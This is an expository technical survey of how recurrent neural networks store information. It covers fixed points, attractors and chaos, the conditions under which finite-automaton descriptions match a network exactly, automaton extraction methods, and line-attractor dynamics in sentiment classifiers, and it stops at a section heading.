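# Attractors, chaos and the limits of symbolic descriptions of neural networks

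## Recurrent networks, attractors and finite automata

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step it computes a new hidden state, which is a vector of real numbers, from the previous hidden state and the next input. Engineers have applied such networks to text, speech and other sequential data, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training sets the parameters of this computation but does not produce a description of the method the network has learned, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

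Researchers have described trained recurrent networks in two ways. Some extract a discrete machine from the network, which consists of a list of states and a rule for moving between them as each input symbol arrives. Others treat the network as a dynamical system and study how its hidden state moves, including where it settles and where it never does. The discrete machine is far easier to read than a few hundred real numbers and can be checked by hand, but it leaves out nearly all of the network's detail. When is such a machine an accurate description of a network that computes with real numbers?

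### How the hidden state moves

In symbols, the network repeats one operation:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state after step t, x(t) is the input at that step, and F is the update function, fixed by training. A separate function, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output. In the simplest design, F multiplies h and x by matrices, adds a constant vector and applies a squashing function such as tanh to each component. Designs with gates, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), have a more complicated F, but the same equation covers them (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*).

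If the input x is constant, F maps each hidden state to the next. A fixed point is a hidden state h* that F leaves unchanged, so F(h*, x) = h*. Whether nearby states move toward h* or away from it usually depends on the Jacobian at h*, the matrix of derivatives of each component of the new state with respect to each component of the old one. One step of the network approximately multiplies a small deviation from h* by this matrix. If the deviation lies along an eigenvector of the Jacobian, the multiplication only rescales it, by a factor equal to the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.5 shrinks the deviation to about a thousandth of its size in ten steps, and an eigenvalue of 2 enlarges it about a thousandfold, provided the enlarged deviation is still small.

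If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, the fixed point is stable and nearby states return to it. If any eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1, the fixed point is unstable. A saddle has eigenvalues of both kinds, so states approach it along some directions and leave along others. This linear approximation is reliable near the fixed point if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. That condition is awkward for networks with long memory, which tend to need eigenvalues very close to 1.

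An attractor is a set of hidden states that nearby states move towards and then stay in. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point. A closed loop that the state goes round forever can also be an attractor. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that end up in that attractor, and saddles often lie on the borders between basins.

### A unit that stores one bit

Take a network whose hidden state is a single number between 0 and 1, and leave out the input for the moment:

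h(t) = σ(10h(t−1) − 5), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

One fixed point is at 0.5, since σ(0) = 0.5, and there are two more near 0.007 and 0.993. Because the state is a single number, the Jacobian is the slope of the update, which equals 10h(1 − h) at a fixed point. At 0.5 the slope is 2.5, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.025 in one step and the fixed point repels nearby states. At each of the outer fixed points the slope is about 0.07, so one step removes about 93 per cent of any small deviation and the fixed point attracts nearby states.

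A state that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.27, 0.09, 0.016, 0.008 and then 0.007. A state that starts at 0.6 mirrors these values and ends at 0.993. After a few steps, the exact starting value is practically unrecoverable, but the state still shows which side of 0.5 it started on, so the unit stores one bit.

Adding an input x inside the bracket makes the update σ(10h − 5 + x). The unit then works as a switch. An input of +10 sets it by sending every state to 0.993 or above, an input of −10 resets it by sending every state to 0.007 or below, and an input of 0 holds it by leaving the state on its side of 0.5. For this unit and these inputs, a two-state description tracks exactly which side the switch is on.

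### Lines, slow points and chaos

Some networks store memory in a continuous line of fixed points rather than in separate ones. Suppose a network's state is two numbers, u and v, which an input x updates to u + x and v/2. With no input, every state on the line v = 0 is a fixed point. The eigenvalue across the line is 0.5, so deviations from it die out, while the eigenvalue along the line is 1, so the position u persists. This is a line attractor, and u holds the running sum of all past inputs. Slightly different sums leave the network at slightly different positions, with no natural boundary between them.

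Training rarely produces an eigenvalue of exactly 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, half of the stored sum is lost after 69 steps. States like these, which the update changes very little, are called slow points. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, gave a method for finding both slow points and true fixed points. They define a quantity q as half the squared speed of the hidden state, and minimise it numerically from many starting states that the network visits during its task. (For a network that updates in discrete steps, the speed is the distance between F(h, x) and h.) A state where q is zero is a fixed point. A state where q has a small positive minimum may be a slow point, and the linear analysis often still works around it. The method also finds saddles, which one would almost never find just by running the network.

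Chaos is bounded motion in which nearby states separate exponentially. The standard measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Follow the network along an input sequence, take the Jacobian J at each step, and apply the whole product to a tiny deviation u of length 1:

λ = lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) · log ‖J(t) · J(t−1) · … · J(1) · u‖

For almost any choice of u, this gives the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. A negative λ means that small deviations die out, a positive λ means chaos, and a λ near zero means that some deviations last for many steps. For the one-bit unit at rest at 0.007, λ is log 0.07, or about −2.7. By comparison, the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part has an exponent of log 2, or about 0.69. Under this rule, an error of one millionth grows to the size of the interval in about twenty steps.

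A network can have a repelling point without being chaotic. The one-bit unit, for example, has a slope of 2.5 at 0.5, so states near 0.5 move away from it, but each state leaves only once and then settles.

The Lyapunov exponent was originally defined for systems without input. In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) computed it for networks that receive a stream of inputs, relying on a theory that gives the same stability for every input sequence from the same stationary source. As the hidden state evolves, they multiply a set of perpendicular vectors by the Jacobian at each step, make them perpendicular again, and average the logarithms of the stretching. A hundred steps on each of ten input sequences were enough for a steady estimate in their networks.

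### Finite automata, functional states and counters

A finite automaton has finitely many states, one of which is the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Each state has an output. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) uses the example of streaming parity, where the output must be 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd. Two states are enough for this task, because the automaton only has to switch states when it reads a one and stay in the same state when it reads a zero.

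Like a finite automaton, a recurrent network moves from state to state under a fixed rule as it reads each symbol, but its states lie in a continuous space. To turn a network into an automaton, van Rossem and Saxe treat the hidden vector after each input sequence as a state, then record which state each further symbol leads to. Two sequences that produce the same vector share a state, because no later input can separate them. If enough vectors coincide that further symbols eventually lead to no new states, the automaton is finite.

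An older method groups nearby hidden vectors into clusters and treats each cluster as a state. Vectors in the same cluster can move to different clusters on the same symbol, so the version described in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) keeps the most common transition for each cluster and symbol. It also uses a further procedure to split states whose transitions conflict.

In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén use the criterion of automata theory, which groups hidden states together if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. A set of such hidden states is a functional state. Closeness is the wrong test because two hidden states can be far apart and never differ in any output, or very close and later give different outputs. In the one-bit unit with set, reset and hold, and with a readout that reports whether the value is above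 or below 0.5, the values 0.02 and 0.4 share a functional state, but 0.49 and 0.51 do not.

Some tasks need infinitely many functional states. The usual example is recognising the language a^n b^n, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A recogniser must accept these strings and reject all others. The continuation bbb completes a valid string after aaa but not after aaaaa, so aaa and aaaaa must leave the recogniser in different functional states. The same holds for any two different numbers of a's, so no finite number of states is enough. A finite automaton can cover the language only up to some limit. Wiles and colleagues mention one with 22 states that accepts only the strings for n from 0 to 10.

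A counter machine, which is a finite automaton with one or more whole-number counters added, has no such difficulty. Merrill (2020) describes several variants in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) give a machine for a^n b^n with a single counter and three control states, one for the a's, one for the b's and one for rejection. Each a adds 1 to the counter and each b subtracts 1. The machine accepts if it ends in the b state with the counter at zero, the only value it can test for. On aabb, the counter goes through 1, 2, 1, 0, and the machine accepts. On aaba, the last a comes after a b, so the machine enters the rejecting state and stays there.

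The table of this machine fits on a few lines, but the number of its configurations (control state together with counter value) is unlimited. A discrete system therefore need not have finitely many configurations, and a network that is not a finite automaton may still have an exact discrete description as a counter machine. Researchers have trained networks on a^n b^n because a machine with a counter can recognise this language and a finite automaton cannot. Counter machines that take one step per symbol cannot recognise palindromes, however, since a palindrome depends on the order of the symbols as well as their number.

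### When a discrete description is faithful

Let p be a function that gives every hidden state a symbol. It divides the space of hidden states into regions, and such a division is a partition. Let d be a transition table that gives the next symbol from the current symbol and the input. The discrete description that p and d make up is faithful if

p(F(h, x)) = d(p(h), x)

for every hidden state h that the network can reach and every input x, and if the output depends on h only through p(h). On the left, the network runs for one step and the observer then reads off the symbol. On the right, the observer reads off the symbol first and then applies the table. The two results must agree every time.

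The same condition appears in several fields. In *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) require it of any simplified description, whether of a brain or a population, that counts as a level in its own right. *Software in the natural world* (2024) uses the term computational closure for a simplification of states and inputs together that yields a new automaton. For discrete-time recurrent neural networks (DTRNNs), *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states the condition in terms of regions. On a given input symbol, every point in the region for one state must land inside the region for the next state. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) note that checking single steps is enough for a general version of the condition. If the symbol is right after one step, the table begins the next step from the right symbol, and so on for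 any finite number of steps.

The requirement on outputs is essential because, without it, giving every hidden state the same symbol would satisfy the equation trivially. Liu and Zhang mention this kind of collapse as a reason why consistency alone proves little. Giving every hidden state its own symbol would satisfy both requirements, but without simplifying anything.

The coarsest faithful description of a network has one symbol for each functional state. If two hidden states share a symbol in a faithful description, the table takes both through the same symbols, and hence the same outputs, whatever inputs follow, so they belong to the same functional state. Conversely, the functional states always make a faithful description, because two hidden states that give the same outputs for every sequence of future inputs still do so after both receive the same next input. A network therefore has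 a faithful description with finitely many symbols exactly when its reachable hidden states fall into finitely many functional states. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to match the smallest automaton that performs the same computation.

Whether a symbolic description of the one-bit unit is exact can depend on the inputs. Suppose the unit starts at 0.007 and each input is either zero or a weak pulse of size 1. The proposed description has two symbols, low and high, and a transition table in which a pulse leaves each symbol unchanged. A hidden state of 0.45 would break this rule, because a pulse would move it to 0.62, from low to high. But no number of these pulses can push the unit above about 0.022. The description is therefore exact, which shows why the condition covers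 only reachable states.

Double the pulse to size 2 and the same table fails, though not at once. Successive pulses raise the state to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10, and after nine in a row it stands at 0.44, which is still low. The tenth takes it to 0.80. An analyst who had tested the table on every sequence of up to nine inputs would have found no error at all. An analyst who had looked for fixed points would have seen the trouble coming, since a constant input of 1 leaves the unit a stable fixed point on the low side and a constant input of 2 leaves it none. (The changeover comes at about 1.81.)

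Discrete descriptions therefore come in three grades:

- An exact description meets the condition for every reachable hidden state, and so it holds for sequences of any length.
- A description that is exact up to a horizon matches the network on all sequences up to some length and fails beyond it. For the table with pulses of size 2 the horizon is nine. As a description of a perfect recogniser of a^n b^n, the 22-state automaton has a horizon of 21, since its first mistake is to reject eleven a's followed by eleven b's.
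- A description that is merely correlated with behaviour may already fail on short sequences. Its symbols carry some information about the hidden state and its table is right more often than chance, but no length is safe.

A table with good average accuracy can still be unreliable over many steps. If it is right on 99 per cent of steps, and its errors are independent and never cancel, it gets through a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. Atay and colleagues measure the failure by the largest gap between the two sides of the condition, and they describe two symptoms. The next symbol may depend on earlier symbols as well as the present one, as it does when the effect of a pulse depends on how many came before. Or the symbols may look random even though the underlying system is deterministic.

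Chaotic systems can easily look random. Suppose we label the two halves of the doubling rule's interval low and high. The value 0.2 goes to 0.4 and stays low, while 0.3 goes to 0.6 and becomes high, so no table can give the symbol that follows low. We can use probabilities instead, and if the starting values are spread evenly over the interval, the next symbol is low or high with probability exactly one half each. *Quasi Markovian behavior in mixing maps* warns that partitions with such exact probabilistic rules are exceptional and do not in general correspond to the quantities an observer cares about.

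## Networks that behave like finite automata

A discrete description is most likely to be exact when a network keeps its memory in separate stable fixed points. Sussillo and Barak found this arrangement in a network trained to store three bits. The network has three inputs, each paired with an output. Each input is zero most of the time but carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1 at random moments. The matching output must take the sign of the latest pulse and hold it. An automaton for this task needs eight states, one for each combination of three signs. In its transition table, a pulse sets one bit and leaves the other two unchanged.

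### Eight memories and the saddles between them

The training did not specify eight stable states. The network had 1,000 tanh units with random connections, and the training algorithm adjusted only the weights leading to the three outputs, which fed back into the units. To see how the trained network stored its bits, Sussillo and Barak ran it through every transition between memories and sampled 600 hidden states at random from its paths. Starting from each of these states, they minimised q, the measure of speed. They switched the inputs off for this step to find where the state rests between pulses.

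The 600 searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions each and served no obvious purpose. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones.

The network switches between memories by passing near these saddles. Each saddle draws in states from a large volume around it, then sends them along its one unstable direction towards one memory or another. Sussillo and Barak checked this on the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by increasing the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle before it fell back to the old memory. Past a certain pulse size, the state crossed over and settled in the new one.

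The eight-state table describes the network well when the pulses are full-size. With weaker pulses it may not, since the table has no entry for a pulse of 0.5, and near the threshold the outcome can depend on exactly where the hidden state was when the pulse arrived. The saddles mark where this happens. The table also doesn't show that some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. The eight memories form the corners of a cube with 12 edges, but there are 16 saddles. Networks that people design to store eight patterns don't have these extra saddles.

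In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) developed this idea into a general method. An excitable network attractor is a set of stable attractors together with the connections along which a sufficient push carries the state from one to the next. It is much like an automaton, with attractors as states and pushes as input symbols. Their algorithm extracts the attractors and connections directly from the path the network's state follows while solving a task. It also suggests looking for errors at inputs that push the state too weakly or into the wrong basin. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi limit their conclusion to tasks with a finite number of stable states, for which their simulations support the method.

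### Building an automaton out of sigmoid units

In the three-bit network, training happened to produce stable states. Omlin and Giles (1994), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how to guarantee them by setting the weights by hand. Their method turns any finite automaton with n states into a network with n + 1 sigmoid units, one for each state and one for the output. The unit for the current state should be high (near 1) and the other state units low (near 0).

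The network is second-order, meaning that each weight multiplies the product of a unit's value and an input's value, so each input symbol switches on its own weight matrix. Suppose the automaton moves from state j to state i on the symbol a. Under a, the connection from unit j to unit i has a weight of +H, which turns unit i on, and the connection from unit j to itself has a weight of −H, which turns unit j off. If the automaton stays in state j, the connection from unit j to itself has a weight of +H instead. Another weight drives the output unit up (+H) if the new state is accepting and down (−H) if it isn't. Every unit also has a constant input of −H/2.

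Leave aside for a moment the small values of the low units. A high value then passes from step to step by the rule

h → σ(Hh − H/2)

With H = 10, this rule is the one-bit unit σ(10h − 5). Its slope at 0.5 is H/4, so its behaviour changes at H = 4. When H is below 4, 0.5 is the only fixed point and every value moves towards it. When H is above 4, 0.5 is an unstable fixed point between a stable low value and a stable high value.

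A parity network, for example, needs one unit for "even" and one for "odd", and a run of ones should make the two swap values at every step. With H = 10, if a disturbance leaves the high unit at 0.8 and the low unit at 0.1, the unit that should be high takes the values 0.88, 0.98 and 0.99 over the next three ones, so the network corrects the disturbance. With H = 3, the weights encode the same automaton, but the high value falls from 1 to 0.82, 0.71, 0.64, 0.59, 0.54 and 0.498. Seven ones in a row are enough to produce a wrong answer, as expected when there is no stable high value.

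In a large network the low units matter too, because many small values can add up. Omlin and Giles derived how large H must be in the worst case, for an automaton of a given size, to keep every high value above 0.5 and every low value below it for ever. They proved that the network then accepts exactly the automaton's language. They also encoded random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states and tested each network on sets of 1,000 strings of up to 1,000 symbols. All three networks classified every string correctly once H passed about 6, whereas the worst-case analysis required 13.8 for the 100-state automaton. However, they found some extreme automata for which H has to grow with the number of states, and they did not claim that training would find weights like these.

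### What robust recognition requires

By Casey's theorem, any network that behaves like a finite automaton must mirror the smallest automaton for its task. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that when the network performs the task robustly, its space of hidden states must therefore contain a closed region for each state of the automaton. These regions do not overlap, and each has a non-empty interior, so at least a small ball fits inside it.

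Noise forces the regions to have some thickness. Suppose noise can shift the hidden state by up to ε at every step and the network must still never make a mistake. Then every point within ε of a state the network visits must lead to the right answers for all possible continuations. All these points therefore belong to one functional state, and its region contains a ball of radius ε. The update must also map each region to a set at least ε inside the next one, or the noise could push the state over the edge.

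The network must therefore have attractors, and Casey described their structure precisely. If the same symbol keeps arriving, the automaton eventually repeats a loop of states, possibly just one, and the network must have an attractor that visits the matching regions in the same order. For parity, a zero leaves the state unchanged, so under a stream of zeros the network must have one attractor for even and another for odd. Under a stream of ones, it must have an attractor that alternates between the two regions. The hand-built network with H = 10 has all three attractors.

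Casey also concluded that noisy networks can compute only what a finite automaton can. The first proof contained an error, which Casey (1998) corrected in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

The theorem is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract an automaton, because it guarantees that the regions exist if a network robustly recognises a regular language, meaning one that some finite automaton can recognise. But the guarantee doesn't cover a network that merely scores well on a test set.

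### Extraction by clustering

The standard test cases for extraction are the seven Tomita grammars, a set of small regular languages over the symbols 0 and 1. One contains all strings without 000, another all strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. Their automata have between three and six states according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, who describe the usual procedure. With the details that Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, supply, it goes as follows:

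1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the recorded states into k clusters, for example with k-means, which assigns each state to the nearest of k centres.
3. For each cluster and symbol, note which cluster the network moves to next. Mark each cluster as accepting or rejecting by majority vote.
4. Minimise the resulting automaton.

Minimisation begins by putting all accepting states in one group and all rejecting states in another. Whenever some symbol takes two members of a group into different groups, the group splits. When no more splits are possible, each group becomes a single state.

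This last step, minimisation, can merge the pieces of a functional state that the clustering has split, but it cannot separate functional states that share a cluster. The analyst has to choose k in advance, so Dave and colleagues extract five automata with increasing numbers of states from each network and keep the one that does best on a validation set.

An older variant, also due to Omlin and Giles, divides each unit's range into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per unit, a network with 50 units has 2^50 cells, or about 10^15.

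Wang and colleagues point out that every method of grouping relies on the hypothesis that the hidden states of a well-trained network already lie in well-separated regions. They found that most types of network yielded worse automata as the grammars became more complex, while second-order networks and a close relative held up best.

### Extraction by queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a method that does not fix the partition in advance. It uses L*, an algorithm published by Angluin in 1987 that learns an automaton from a teacher able to answer two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string is in the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher is given a complete automaton and either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string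 on which the automaton is wrong.

The trained network serves as the teacher, and a membership query only requires running it on the string. For example, a network that computes parity accepts strings with an odd number of ones. It rejects the empty string and 0 but accepts 1, so 1 must lead to a new state. It accepts 10 and rejects 11, and both results fit the two states L* already has. The table now has an entry for each state and symbol, so L* presents its two-state automaton in an equivalence query.

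That query is the hard part, because nobody can check a network on every string. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton, which they get from a partition of the hidden states. At the outset the partition has a single region that covers the whole space. The method then explores both automata in parallel, shortest strings first, and pairs each region with the L* state that the same string reaches. It looks for two kinds of conflict:

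- The network and the L* automaton may disagree about a string. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve its automaton.
- One region may end up paired with two different L* states. L* always presents a minimal automaton, so some continuation must separate these two states. The method adds this continuation to the strings that led to the region and runs the results through the network. If the network contradicts the L* automaton on any of them, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the network itself distinguishes hidden states that share a region, and the method splits the region.

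A split normally adds one region. The first split is coarser, cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting states differ most, because otherwise the method tended to accept tiny, wrong automata. The method separates two hidden states only when the network gives different outputs for them after the same continuation, so it applies the criterion for functional states rather than closeness. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, and every state in the final automaton has a concrete string to justify it. The method cannot guarantee that the final automaton matches the network, because the two automata may agree with each other while the network differs from both on a string that neither exploration reached.

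When a small automaton exists, the method is quick. Weiss and colleagues trained networks of gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) on the seven Tomita grammars and recovered the right automaton each time in under two seconds. They then trained networks on random languages defined by ten-state automata over three symbols, and allowed 30 seconds to extract an automaton from each network. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and the ninth had 155. On random strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the automata agreed with their networks at least 99.8 per cent of the time on average. By contrast, dividing the range of each unit in two did not produce a complete automaton for these networks in 1,000 seconds, and the partial results often had more than 60,000 states.

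The method can also test the network. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple e-mail addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction showed that the network also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds. L* produced an automaton with 134 states for this network, but the automaton's accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the extraction ran out of time on the next refinement. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. They found many such networks with perfect scores.

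No finite automaton recognises a language of balanced brackets with letters allowed in between, because the nesting can go arbitrarily deep. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. In 400 seconds, L* reached a depth of eight for both a GRU and an LSTM network, while random sampling reached depths of two and three. Such automata are at best exact up to a limited depth, which increases as the analyst runs the search for longer. Near the end of the GRU run, the search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on its training set of more than 44,000 strings.

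### Disagreements between extracted automata

Dave and colleagues compared clustering and L* on more than 3,000 networks of four types, trained on the Tomita grammars and four bracket languages with ten random starting points each. For fully trained networks on the Tomita grammars, the two methods produced about equally accurate automata, but of very different sizes. The language of strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones needs only four states, but L* sometimes returned more than 200, while clustering stayed below ten for most starting points.

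They also stopped training some networks early, once validation accuracy had passed 85 per cent. Clustering still extracted fairly stable automata from these networks, but L* failed to extract a valid automaton from LSTMs and GRUs for two of the grammars. On the bracket languages, the accuracy of the L* automata varied by 16 to 22 percentage points between starting points for two network types. Second-order networks gave the most consistent results, with a spread of 0.5 to 3 points under either method.

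Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better method, but that depends on what the automaton is for. They scored each automaton on how well it classified strings of the language. A half-trained network does not compute the language, so an extraction that reproduces its mistakes scores lower than one that smooths them over. Some of the 200-state automata may be poor extractions, but others may be fairly good descriptions of messy networks. Weiss and colleagues had already reported that L* builds large automata and runs out of time when a network has failed to generalise. For interpreting the network, a small, tidy automaton could be more misleading than a large one.

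In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) found the same difference between the language and the network. They trained networks on about 500 random regular languages and tried to read off the state of each language's smallest automaton from the hidden state. A linear classifier was not very accurate, and it did worse for larger automata. Nonlinear classifiers were no better. Accuracy became high only after the researchers merged a few of the automaton's states, which gives a coarser machine that accepts every string in the language and some others.

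This is consistent with Casey's theorem, which requires a separate region for every state of the smallest automaton only in networks that get every string right. Michalenko and colleagues trained their networks to a threshold accuracy on random samples. If two states lead to different answers only on rare strings, a network can fail to distinguish them and still reach that threshold.

According to *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines*, Kolen and Pollack objected that automaton extraction can return a finite machine that does not reflect the network's computation at all. The paper cites Casey's theorem against this objection. The theorem shows that networks can organise themselves as automata, but an analyst still has to establish that a particular network has done so.

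### How training merges states

None of this explains why gradient descent on short strings should produce a network that works on strings of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe studied this question using the streaming parity task. They trained a network of 100 units on all sequences of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data to track how it changed.

At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training sequence, which amounts to memorising the answers. States began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero, and kept merging until the automaton was finite. At that point the error on long sequences dropped suddenly for all lengths at once. The network made no errors even on sequences of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on.

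Their explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two sequences have nearby hidden states and require the same answers, and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other sequence's hidden state toward the first's also moves its output toward the correct answer, so gradient descent can reduce the error by pulling the two states together. If the sequences ever require different answers after the same continuation, the error grows as their states get closer, so the states stay apart. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on all future outputs, so they passed the test for functional states.

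van Rossem and Saxe also derived a rough condition for when a pair that agrees on all future outputs will merge:

C < N · G^(n − m)

Here G is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances between hidden states at each step, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, n is the length of the shortest continuation in the training data, N is the number of continuations, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. Small initial weights make G less than 1, so the right-hand side grows with m. Because the untrained network shrinks distances at every step, the hidden states for two long sequences start close together. Those for short sequences start further apart and may never merge.

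The experiments show the sharp threshold that the condition predicts. With too little data or too large initial weights, the network fit its training set but did no better than chance on sequences of 100 symbols. Past the threshold, its accuracy jumped from 50 to 100 per cent. The condition also predicts that some redundant states will remain. After training, the automaton had many more than two states because some equivalent pairs never merged, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity machine. An analyst who counted clusters of hidden states would therefore overestimate the number of functional states, though the automaton would still be exact.

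The theory models the network as a flexible smooth function and describes two hidden states at a time, leaving out noise and most details of the architecture. Still, van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour in networks with tanh units and on tasks from randomly generated automata.

### Longer strings, larger automata

Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025), in *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, tested how far such generalisation extends, using automata of up to 105 states. Their tasks come from software and hardware verification, where a typical rule is "whenever a request arrives, a response eventually follows". Such rules apply to infinite sequences. Pert and colleagues used sequences with a finite beginning u followed by a block v that repeats forever, and gave the network each sequence as the finite string u$v. The strings that represent acceptable sequences form an ordinary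 regular language.

They trained a simple recurrent network with 256 units on each of 27 tasks, using strings of 2 to 64 symbols, and tested it on strings of up to 512. Accuracy on strings longer than those used in training was above 99.9 per cent on 23 tasks and above 98 per cent on two more. It was not noticeably lower for larger automata. However, each result comes from a single training run, and testing a sample of strings cannot prove that a network matches its automaton exactly.

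The two failures look much like a horizon. Both networks were perfect at all the training lengths and well beyond them, but accuracy began to fall sharply at about 300 symbols in one and 345 in the other, and eventually fell to chance. Both automata have an accepting state that no later symbol can leave, so once a string reaches it, the network's state must preserve that information through every later symbol. Pert and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but have not confirmed it. A slow point in place of a true fixed point would produce the same pattern, because the network's answers would stay correct until its state drifted across a boundary. The search for fixed and slow points could settle the question.

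### Why small errors do not build up

Noise during training seems to push networks towards true fixed points. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation function and found that the units tended to saturate, settling near the extremes of their range, where the function's slope is small. The hidden states then formed clusters, and each symbol took each cluster to a definite next cluster. The hidden state returned to its cluster after being randomly perturbed. This is stronger evidence than good clustering, because it tests what the network does from states it would not normally visit.

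A small calculation shows how much this pull is worth. Suppose that something shifts the hidden state by up to e at every step, and that the update multiplies any existing deviation by a factor c. After many steps the total deviation is at most

e + ce + c²e + … = e/(1 − c)

provided that c is less than 1. The one-bit unit at rest near 0.007 has a c of about 0.07. If every step adds an error of 0.01, the unit settles about 0.011 away from its resting value and stays there, whether the sequence has a hundred symbols or a million. With c equal to 1, as on a line attractor, fifty such errors add up to 0.5, enough to carry the unit from its low value across the border to high.

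## Sentiment classifiers that remember along a line

A line attractor does not correct errors along its length, so it is poorly suited to protecting a single bit but well suited to keeping a running total. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* that networks trained to classify the sentiment of reviews keep such a total.

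They trained three types of gated network (LSTM, GRU and UGRNN) and a simple network without gates to classify text as positive or negative. The data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Each network processed a text one word at a time and classified it after the last word.

For comparison, they used a bag-of-words model, which gives every word a fixed score and adds up the scores, ignoring word order. On Yelp, this model classified 93.4 per cent of the test reviews correctly, while the three gated networks got between 95 and 96 per cent. On IMDB, it was more accurate than all four networks. Adding up word scores is therefore nearly enough for the task, and the networks turned out to be doing mostly that.

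### The fixed points and the effect of a word

Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the LSTM trained on Yelp in most detail. Two or three directions captured about 90 per cent of the variation in its hidden states over 1,000 test reviews. With the input set to zero, the search for fixed and slow points found about 500 states that hardly moved. They lay along a single curve, from negative verdicts at one end to positive at the other, and the readout weights pointed along it. When the researchers started the network from a randomly chosen state it had visited and gave it no input, it nearly stopped moving within a few steps.

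To see how words move the state along this curve, they approximated the network near each fixed point h* by a linear system:

Δh(t) = A · Δh(t−1) + B · x(t)

Here Δh is the deviation from h*, A is the Jacobian with respect to the hidden state, and B is the matching matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. In a linear system the effects of different words simply add. A word x that arrives k steps before the end of the review contributes

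λ^k · (ℓ · Bx) · r

along each eigenvector r of A, where λ is the eigenvalue. The vector ℓ is the matching left eigenvector, which picks out how much of the word's immediate effect Bx lies along r. The number ℓ · Bx is in effect the word's score.

For nearly all the eigenvectors, λ^k shrinks to almost nothing within a few words. But at each fixed point, one eigenvalue was very close to 1, and its eigenvector pointed along the curve. Words that the bag-of-words model scored as positive moved the state one way along this eigenvector, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. This held at fixed points all along the curve, so "great" had a similar effect whether the review so far was positive or negative.

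An eigenvalue λ gives a memory time of τ = 1/|ln λ|, the number of steps in which a stored quantity falls to about 37 per cent of its original size. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives about 100 steps and an eigenvalue of 0.999 about 1,000. In the Yelp LSTM, memory times were about 1,000 words along the slowest direction and about 100 words along each of the next two. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of it the first word still has about 84 per cent of its effect along the slowest direction and about 17 per cent along a direction with a memory time of 100 words.

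Starting from the network's true state, the linear approximation predicts the next state with an error of about 10 per cent of the state's size. These errors accumulate over many steps, and the linearised network was a much worse classifier than the LSTM. The linearisation is therefore good evidence for how a single word affects the network, but not a reliable model of the network over a whole review. However, a linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM's accuracy.

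The same arrangement appeared across architectures and datasets, although the networks without gates were less regular. The ungated network trained on Yelp, for example, had an unstable oscillation.

### How "not" and "extremely" change later words

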